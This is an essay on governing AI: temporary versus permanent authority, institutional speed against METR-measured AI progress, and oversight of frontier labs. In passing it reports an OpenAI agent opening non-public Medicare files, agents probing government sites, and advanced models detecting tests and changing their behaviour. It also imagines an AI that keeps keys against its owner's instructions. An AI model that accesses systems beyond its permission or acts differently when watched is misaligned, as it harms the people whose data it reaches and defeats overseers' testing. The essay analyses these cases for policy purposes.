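Many dangers have more specific remedies. Bostrom lists several for biology, including background checks in some laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make synthetic DNA, so that not just anyone can buy a DNA synthesis machine. States have also solved some global problems without a world government. The Montreal Protocol, for example, phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

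Bostrom answers that each such measure covers only some dangers, perhaps for a limited time, and would not help against a weapon made from ordinary materials. That is true, but it doesn't show that the general remedy is worth its risks. The first row of the calculation compared the authority with doing nothing. Suppose narrower measures could cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.3% without creating any risk of tyranny. The authority's only added benefit would then be the further cut to 0.1%, and its highest acceptable chance of tyranny would fall from 60% to 18%. Advocates of keeping power temporary need such measures to work reasonably well, but not perfectly.

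### Permanent limits and permanent rulers

Much of the case for lasting authority supports permanent limits on a few acts rather than a permanent ruler. A constitution can forbid slavery forever while voters replace every official who enforces the ban. Bostrom's argument for preventive policing likewise concerns acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not justify letting the same authority run schools or choose a country's religion. However, he acknowledges that the vulnerable world hypothesis alone does not require legitimate means, and that a superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also, in theory, provide the necessary protection.

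A ban can be permanent even if the people who enforce it are regularly replaced. For example, a treaty could permanently forbid anyone to possess certain engineered viruses, with a world inspectorate to enforce it. Each inspector would serve one six-year term, and courts in several countries could overturn the inspectorate's orders. If an inspector took bribes or persecuted a rival scientist, governments could remove him without making the viruses legal.

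Somebody may invent a virus that is not on the list. If the inspectorate can add the virus immediately, it can also add harmless research it dislikes, and a limit on a few acts may grow into a general power over science. If dozens of governments must approve each addition, the instructions for making the virus may spread before they agree. One compromise is to let the inspectorate ban something at once but require governments to confirm the ban within a few months. An unnecessary ban would then lapse, but a necessary one might also lapse if a single government could block its confirmation.

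The inspectorate must also be strong enough to overcome anyone who breaks the treaty, including a powerful state. Inspectors with that much force might refuse to leave when their terms ended. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. If machines enforced the treaty, whether the term limit held would depend on whom the machines obeyed when the inspectors disputed a vote. Robot soldiers would face a similar problem if a president and a court gave them conflicting orders.

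## The case for keeping power temporary and open to challenge

Some people oppose creating any authority, however useful, over AI or exercised through AI, that the public could not later remove. They would apply this to a world inspectorate, an AI company or the software in a benefits office. Even a well-meaning permanent ruler could be mistaken, and some opponents think his subjects would lose something important even if he never made a mistake.

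### Bad rulers and kind masters

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asked what kind of constitution lets people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wanted this more practical question to replace the question of who should rule, which political thinkers had asked from Plato to Marx. His answer was a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. Voters make serious mistakes, including about how much power to give a leader, so he valued democracy as a protection against tyranny and not as the people's right to rule.

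Popper's question is useful for AI because we can ask it without settling whether machines would govern better than people. Even if they would, an update or a change in circumstances could make a good system fail, and people would need a way to remove it. Voters must also know whom to blame. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because the members of a coalition can all avoid responsibility. Many people reject his view of coalitions, but blame is even harder to assign in automated government. A minister can blame the supplier, who can blame the rules that the minister's office provided. Voters may dismiss the minister without affecting whoever caused the harm.

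The philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to a ruler who does no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, he thinks people are free to the extent that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their affairs, a condition called non-domination. In the standard example, a slave has a kindly master who leaves him alone. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, the slave would be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to please his master. People governed by a benevolent AI system might likewise learn which words in an application get a favourable decision, which would make them better off without giving them any more control over the system.

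Critics reply that non-domination is just a secure form of non-interference. If engineers could guarantee that an AI ruler would never mistreat anyone, these critics could ask what was still missing. The answer depends on what makes power arbitrary. On one definition, power is not arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules control it. A machine that never departed from its published rules might meet this standard more easily than any human official. On another definition, which Pettit favours, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it.

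Pettit illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back tomorrow. An AI system could hold the keys on the same terms. But if it kept them after the notice ran out because it had calculated that she would be healthier without them, it would dominate her. Anyone who wants all power to be temporary needs this democratic definition, because the other definition would permit permanent rule by a machine that obeyed its own rules.

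People can control officials without constantly interfering with them. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) describes "standby" control, in which citizens could act against officials but choose not to, and officials behave better because they know citizens could act. Citizens can have this control through elections, courts, protests, the press and laws that make officials give reasons. *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2004) had already extended Pettit's combination of elections and contestation to international bodies. A treaty inspectorate might therefore answer to the public without a world election, provided that people could challenge its orders and sometimes win.

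### Officials who can refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks the public also needs protection that comes from inside the government. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, he argues that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue with one another, object to their superiors and delay orders they think are wrong. Livermore thinks even an elected government should meet such resistance, because it slows hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Theories of management usually treat this resistance as a defect, because an agent is supposed to do what the person in charge wants.

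Livermore's argument applies to good software as well as bad. Even if engineers remove bias from a system and make it explain its decisions, a perfectly obedient administration would still contain nobody who could be persuaded or might refuse. Better software would also make it harder to justify keeping human officials. Livermore reserves "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and uses "algoarchy" for government in which the places where people could resist have disappeared. Putting a human in the loop isn't enough to prevent algoarchy, since isolated workers who click "approve" all day have only formal control.

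Livermore discusses Albania, whose government announced that an AI system would choose the winners of all its supply contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year. He thinks this may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem, but it could also do political harm. An official who gives a contract to his cousin is corrupt, whereas one who steers work to a community just entering political life may be helping to include it, and may also be building an alliance that could challenge the governing coalition. Software that cannot distinguish these cases might remove a source of opposition along with the corruption.

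The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because an official who can steer a contract towards an excluded community can also steer it away, and a caseworker with discretion may be prejudiced instead of sympathetic. Popper complained that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold to account. Livermore therefore relies on officials whom voters cannot easily remove to protect the public from elected politicians.

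Livermore accepts that governments can automate some functions but gives no general test for choosing them. One possible test is how much a ruler would gain from perfect obedience in each function. A ruler would gain a lot from obedient police and vote counters, but very little from a machine that renewed driving licences. But a government could abuse even routine work, for example by ordering its benefits software to delay payments in districts that had voted for the opposition. Human caseworkers might refuse such an order or tell a journalist. This is a reason to keep some people doing routine work who understand it well enough to notice such an order.

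Friction can also paralyse a government. Pettit responds that a state can disperse power without going as far as the United States, and gives Australia as an example. Australian legislators choose the prime minister and normally vote with their party, so a lobbyist must win over a party or a minister. In Washington, a lobbyist may need to persuade only a few legislators, sometimes just one. Australia still has independent courts, an electoral commission and an ombudsman who investigates complaints against officials. Pettit tentatively suggests that this arrangement explains Australia's lower levels of gridlock and lobbying. But a prime minister with a loyal majority also faces fewer obstacles in parliament, so it matters more that officials and judges can refuse unlawful orders.

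### What a successful challenge needs

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, identify three things people need to contest decisions about AI: the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent information. They write mainly about companies, but their conditions apply equally to the invented benefits office, whose software underrates illnesses with intermittent symptoms.

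A claimant refused by software sees only their own case and may take it for a single bad decision. A patients' association that collected 300 refusals could show that the software regularly misjudged a type of illness, but Cohen and Suzor point out that most procedures for challenging automated decisions are for individual complaints. Legislators could allow the association to challenge the rule behind the refusals on behalf of everyone it affects, and to take part in writing its replacement.

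Challengers also benefit from having several ways to apply pressure. Australia's robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to pursue people for supposed welfare debts, was error-prone and illegal. Exposing this took direct complaints, a social media campaign, a whistle-blower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission. The challengers succeeded, but the case also shows how much effort a challenge can require.

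Separation of powers would divide the software supplier's three jobs of maintaining the rules, running the system and assessing its accuracy. A public medical board could set the rules while an outside auditor tested the results. The auditor should sell nothing else to the supplier, and neither the supplier nor the minister should be able to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. Cohen and Suzor prefer several partly independent bodies that check one another to one body that can overrule everyone. They cite OpenAI, where in 2023 a non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and persuasive reasons. The board had the formal power to remove him, but investors and staff forced his return, and most of the board resigned.

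Independent information matters because whoever chooses what to publish also influences what critics examine. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the design of online archives of political advertisements affected which election stories journalists covered. The benefits office could publish its audits and their methods, and let claimants report errors to a public register. It could also have human caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answers. Suppose the caseworkers approved 60% of the sampled claims for intermittent illnesses and the software approved 35% of them. Critics would then have a figure that the supplier had not produced, though the difference would not prove that the caseworkers were right.

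Even if claimants had all of this and won the argument, the minister might still be unable to end the contract. Cohen and Suzor present their conditions as a starting point, and their list should also include a usable alternative to the current supplier. The state could keep the caseworkers who decide the sample, and it could own the rules and records so that another supplier could take over. Both precautions cost money even in years when nobody needs them, so they are tempting to cut.

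### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely. He therefore suggests that every major new law or institution should have a sunset clause, perhaps of 20 years.

MacAskill thinks temporary arrangements matter most where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as how to govern a project to build AGI, who should own resources in space and what rights AI systems should have. If AI systems can suffer, a permanent rule that treats them as property could be a terrible wrong. But if every AI system received a vote, they might multiply so quickly that they soon held almost all the votes. A temporary rule would let people learn more before making either choice permanent, although it might be hard to take votes back from a new majority.

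MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations over permanent ones started five years later. The permanent agreements came into force four years after that. He reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is encouraging, but an AGI project might be able to defy its members, which a satellite network could not do.

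MacAskill does not specify who should reauthorise a commitment, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose six governments set up an AGI project under a charter that expires after five years. Neither the project's directors nor its AI systems should be able to extend the charter, since both might try to keep their positions. The six national legislatures could instead vote separately, after hearing from auditors with their own access to the technology, and renewal could require four approvals. No single country could then end the project, which would reduce the danger Madison saw in letting a faction block renewal.

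The charter must also specify what happens if the legislatures refuse renewal. If the project simply closed, there might be nobody left to guard its most dangerous models, and legislators would feel they had to vote yes. The project could instead stop training new models and keep the existing ones secure while the governments negotiated. The governments would also need a physical means of enforcing the decision, such as control of the data centres' electricity supply, because otherwise the project could ignore the expiry date.

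Five years may be far too long if AI makes research much faster. MacAskill suggests that a commitment could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. Suppose the project uses one unit of computation in its first year and the charter expires after 40 units. If annual use triples each year, the charter expires at the end of the fourth year. If it grows tenfold each year, the charter expires less than four months into the third year. But computation is an imperfect measure of change, because better methods can achieve more with the same amount. The project would also have a reason to under-report its use, and legislators would need just as long to deliberate even if the deadline came sooner.

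MacAskill would also delay some decisions. Countries could restrict the use of resources in space until they agreed how to share them, perhaps under rules that took effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They could slow AI research by requiring human decisions along the way. He recognises that a country that slows down alone might lose its lead, but he hopes rival governments will cooperate, because neither wants extremely rapid upheaval and each could probably tell if the other cheated.

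### Permanent rules for temporary power

A government with a bare majority can keep its power if a bare majority is enough to repeal the rule that power must expire. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of winning each renewal vote. If the votes are independent, he has only about a 35% chance of winning ten in a row, so repeated votes threaten even a strong incumbent. But they would also threaten democracy if each generation voted on whether to keep elections. People who want power to stay temporary therefore have a reason to make leaders face repeated votes while protecting the requirement to hold those votes from repeal.

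Popper thought no majority should have the right to abolish democracy, though many constitutions would allow a two-thirds or three-quarters majority to do so. This rule would help answer an objection in Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats*, that his definition of democracy is no help when voters remove the people who believe in it. Their successors would have no right to cancel the next election. They might cancel it anyway, and the rule would then depend on soldiers, officials or machines refusing to help them.

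A permanent rule requiring elections would still let each generation change almost everything else. Jefferson might object that such a rule lets one generation bind the next, but a generation that abolished elections would also take the choice away from its successors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that are open only to endorsed sources of change, and an institution of this kind could permanently guarantee a vote while leaving the result open.

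The designers of a system that keeps power open to challenge would still have to decide which sources of change to endorse. Popper wanted something close to a two-party system, while Pettit thinks citizens should be able to start referendums on the framework of government itself. Even a permanent right of the majority to dismiss the government leaves open whether AI systems count towards the majority. It is safer to make only a few things permanent, such as regular elections, freedom to organise against the government and a vote count that the losers can check. Later generations could then change the voting system without losing the power to change it again.

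Somebody must also interpret these few rules, and an interpreter nobody could remove would be the kind of authority the rules are supposed to prevent. Constitutional courts already pose this problem, but judges retire and depend on others to enforce their rulings. An AI interpreter might do neither, so it would need a fixed term and a successor it had no part in choosing.

### Incumbents, money and emergencies

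Temporary bodies often have both good and selfish reasons to ask for more time. The directors of the AGI project could warn that rivals would overtake it if the legislatures let the charter lapse, and perhaps nobody outside it would know enough to disagree. Michels saw the same advantage in union leaders who threatened to resign. The governments could require the project to train its possible replacements from the start, and could make each renewal need a larger majority than the last. A rising threshold would also make it easier for a minority to end something valuable, so it best suits bodies whose work can safely continue in a reduced form.

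Frequent contests may favour groups with the resources to keep taking part. Cohen and Suzor cite findings that technology companies give more attention to groups that bring in revenue, and that industry has long dominated the committees that write technical standards. Even Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, two online schemes for public participation, tended to attract the same well-connected people. Governments could pay for other groups to take part, open committee leadership to challenge and let dissenting members publish their opinions. They could also hold fewer, more important contests, since a vote on a project's charter every five years might attract more public attention than a monthly consultation.

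In an emergency, even a short delay could be deadly. Officials could act first and seek confirmation afterwards, as the treaty inspectorate would when it banned a new virus, but this works only if someone can reverse the action. Irreversible actions, such as a missile strike or the public release of a dangerous model, should need a second person's approval beforehand. Whoever declares the emergency should not gain power from it. An attack that unfolds in seconds may leave no time for a second approval. People would then have to rely on an automatic defence whose limits they had agreed in advance, and accept that nobody could challenge it until it had finished.

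MacAskill also gives an argument for putting one decision-maker in charge. Suppose a good future requires success at two separate tasks. If different groups handle them and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25%. A single ruler who would get either both right or both wrong could be the better choice even with only a 40% chance of being right. MacAskill doesn't conclude that anyone should seize power. He warns that people who seek power may be wrong about how well they would use it, and he thinks people with diverse moral views should keep enough influence for better arguments to win over time.

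The calculation also treats each decision as final. If each group could recognise a failure and try once more with a fresh 50% chance, its chance of success would rise to 75%, and the chance that both succeeded would be about 56%. A single ruler could try again too, but he would judge the results by the same values that had led him to fail, and nobody could make him admit the failure. The groups lose their advantage if they cannot tell they have failed, or if they find out too late to try again.

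## Can institutions keep pace with AI?

A second attempt helps only if people learn in time that the first one failed. Lawyers worried about this kind of delay long before anyone applied the concern to AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped popularise the name "pacing problem" for it in a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that the problem arises because legislators write statutes as if the technology will stay much as it is, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those statutes have become slower.

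David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would ease Marchant's problem but would do little about Collingridge's dilemma, because a law passed early rests on guesses about the harm. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. In the invented benefits office, that would have meant keeping forty caseworkers even though the office didn't need them yet.

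Judging whether an institution is keeping pace is easier if we look at what it has to do: notice a problem, understand it, decide on a response, enforce the decision and revise it if it turns out to be wrong. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, use a similar picture from older political science, in which institutions take in demands from the public, process them and report back. AI can overload this process without anyone breaking a rule. An agency that invites public comments might receive a million coherent submissions, each from a real person using a chatbot. Officials could not read them all, and they could no longer tell from a well-argued letter how much its sender knew or cared.

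An institution's response is fast enough if it finishes before the harm becomes hard to undo. Five years may be soon enough for some harms but too late for others, so comparing the speed of institutions with that of AI can't establish whether institutions are keeping pace, though it does show where to look for problems.

### How fast AI is improving

The most quoted measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from that duration. The 50% horizon is the task duration at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

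METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days using an enlarged set of tasks, compared with 109 days using the old set. People now often quote a doubling time of about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

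The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings had a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the doubling time could change too.

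Measurements are least reliable for the newest systems because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noisy human timings might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60%.

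A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and that one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

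In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the measure fails even for AI companies' own work. On tasks that staff actually gave to AI, systems succeeded 80% of the time for tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for vague requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave much of the gap unexplained.

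METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Progress on work that a computer can check remained exponential, but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. That is discouraging for oversight, because overseers need good evaluations most, and for now AI may be helping the people who train models more than those who check them.

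### Whether the pace is itself rising

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

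Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR also accepts that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was.

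AI can speed up research without starting a process that feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the difference. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, C the capability of AI systems and Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With human labour and computing power held constant, progress accelerates by itself only if:

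ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. This effect is usually well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The product represents the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. With invented values of 0.5 for the first term, 0.6 for AI's effect on research and 0.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, the total is 0.8 and progress would gradually slow. If AI's effect on research doubled to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

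Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, and that this figure is rising. They call the calculation tentative, and it relies on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are poor evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff told METR that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

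They add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions were met. This inertia would probably do more to protect hospitals and courts than to restrain an AI company, whose managers can give a new system to their own researchers the day its training ends. AI might also improve mainly at AI research for a while, in which case the wider economy would look much as before and people outside the companies would have little reason to notice the progress.

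### The timetable of AI laws

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire, were due to begin the same month. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. In the United States, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028.

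If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 48 times (2^(39/7)) in 39 months. If they double every four months, they grow about 860 times (2^(39/4)). Starting from ten-minute tasks, AI would reach tasks that take a person eight hours at the slower rate, or three and a half working weeks at the faster one. The slower rate fits 2021 to 2024 better, since the faster one is recent. Extending the faster rate from the proposal to December 2027 gives a factor of about 880,000, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a legislator.

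Laws don't have to change in proportion to AI's abilities, even though AI can do tasks 860 times as long. Speed limits still apply to cars with better engines, and fraud is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, under privacy rules that legislators had passed years earlier. Slow adoption also gives institutions more time to respond to harms that depend on AI being widely used.

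Legislators can also plan for revision. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change this threshold without a new Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. Both methods shorten revision, the last step, by delegating it. They also move power from elected legislators to officials, who must then be competent enough to use it.

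One advantage of the AI Act's slow passage was that legislators could add dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked, after such models became prominent. If the EU had finished in 18 months, the Act would have taken effect in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would have needed amendment almost at once. This illustrates Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used.

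The later postponement is harder to excuse. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, so most of the delay came from turning general duties into tests that somebody could apply. The postponement itself passed quickly by comparison, becoming law in July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. This shows that EU legislators can act in months when they want to, although agreement was probably easier because the change was much narrower than the original Act and relieved companies of a deadline.

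### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, more than ten weeks after the agent opened the files. Even a well-funded regulator with a perfect law could not have responded in that time, because it would not have known that anything had happened.

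New York's RAISE Act would shorten part of such a delay by requiring large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia after it found out, so a similar rule could have saved at least a week if it covered this kind of incident. It would not have shortened the time between June and August, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows about the incident. A company that rarely checks what its agents have done could comply with the rule and still report every incident long after it happened.

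Governments could set a standard for detection as well, for example by requiring developers to review certain agent actions within a day. They could also monitor their own files more closely, which doesn't depend on a company's honesty. Because neither measure requires predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030, detection may be the easiest step to speed up, and the other steps can't begin until a problem is detected.

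### Overseers who cannot judge what they oversee

Institutions may find a problem harder to understand than to notice. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that theories of government rarely mention their assumption that overseers can independently evaluate whatever they oversee. Rost calls this assumption "cognitive comparability" and asks what happens as AI becomes more capable than the people who supervise it.

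He rates six arrangements on six requirements, including accountability and Pettit's non-domination. The arrangements range from COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to the most advanced AI models. COMPAS performs only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Defendants cannot inspect it because its method is a trade secret, but a court order to disclose the method would largely solve that. Some of the most advanced models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so an overseer could have every file the company holds and still not know how such a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

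The FDA is between these extremes. Rost rates its accountability as strong because the agency publishes its reasons for approvals and can recall a device. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI, so its reviewers had mostly examined narrow systems that they could still assess.

Across the six cases, Rost finds that the public's ability to understand and contest decisions suffers more consistently than the ability to correct a system or shut it down, which makes sense because a person can disconnect a machine without following its reasoning. But the pattern rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he offers it as a hypothesis. The voluntary commitments that govern the most capable models are weak partly because companies wrote them that way, so his sample cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from those of systems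 that are too capable to oversee.

Overseers might not need to be as capable as what they oversee. They can test results, compare one company's system with another's, or use AI tools they trust, though METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that such tools still need a lot of human help. If a model may go into use unless a regulator proves it dangerous, every gap in the regulator's understanding favours the developer. Overseers could instead require the developer to convince the regulator first, so that such gaps cause delay. Jefferson wanted to shift the burden of proof in this way for old laws. However, useful systems would have to wait while the regulator learned, and a regulator who feared blame might never feel sure enough to approve anything.

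### Bringing evaluators inside

Institutions could move faster if evaluators had access to models while companies were still developing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and a dangerous model could do harm inside a company long before its release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to do the work itself, but its point about timing is sound. For example, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and while they were there the company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

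In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR can object to them in public. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Evaluators at the lowest of three access levels need Anthropic's permission to publish.

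This could cut the time needed for both noticing and understanding from months to days. It depends heavily on the company, though. Anthropic chose its evaluators and set their levels of access, and Mother Jones notes that such access remains at companies' discretion. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a researcher who co-wrote its November study received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR now requires evaluators in that position to withdraw.

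The small number of researchers is another limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of inspectors who rotate between assignments. The bigger difference may be that Anthropic can end the researchers' access, whereas a bank has no such power over its inspectors.

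Governments could give private evaluators some of that authority. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that a government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. These regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But developers would prefer the most lenient regulator, much as banks before 2008 took risky securities to the rating agencies that were likely to grade them well. The government could prevent this only by checking the regulators, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped to buy. Assigning regulators at random would help, because a regulator gains less from leniency if developers cannot choose it.

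### Slowing AI down

The other response is to slow AI down so that institutions have more time. Arithmetically, this is equivalent to speeding institutions up. Suppose a law takes 39 months to pass and AI time horizons double every four months. Time horizons would grow about 860-fold before the law passed. Slowing AI so that they double every eight months would reduce that growth to about 29-fold, and so would passing the law in half the time. Rushing a law leaves less time for scrutiny and public argument, while slowing AI delays any benefits it would bring and requires competitors to hold back together.

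Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposing embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

Companies have already shown that they can stop quickly. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). No legislature could have acted so fast. But if horizons double every four months, a two-week delay leaves them only about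 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and nobody outside the company had a right to challenge either decision.

AI companies' promises to pause development have proved easy to revise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but outsiders would most want a pause when the race is close. In November the blogger thezvi quoted Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, in *AI R&D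 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her view does not bind the company, even if it is right.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, has the same weakness because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord may still have done some good, because Anthropic cited it when announcing METR's access two weeks later. But a company could end such access without breaking any law.

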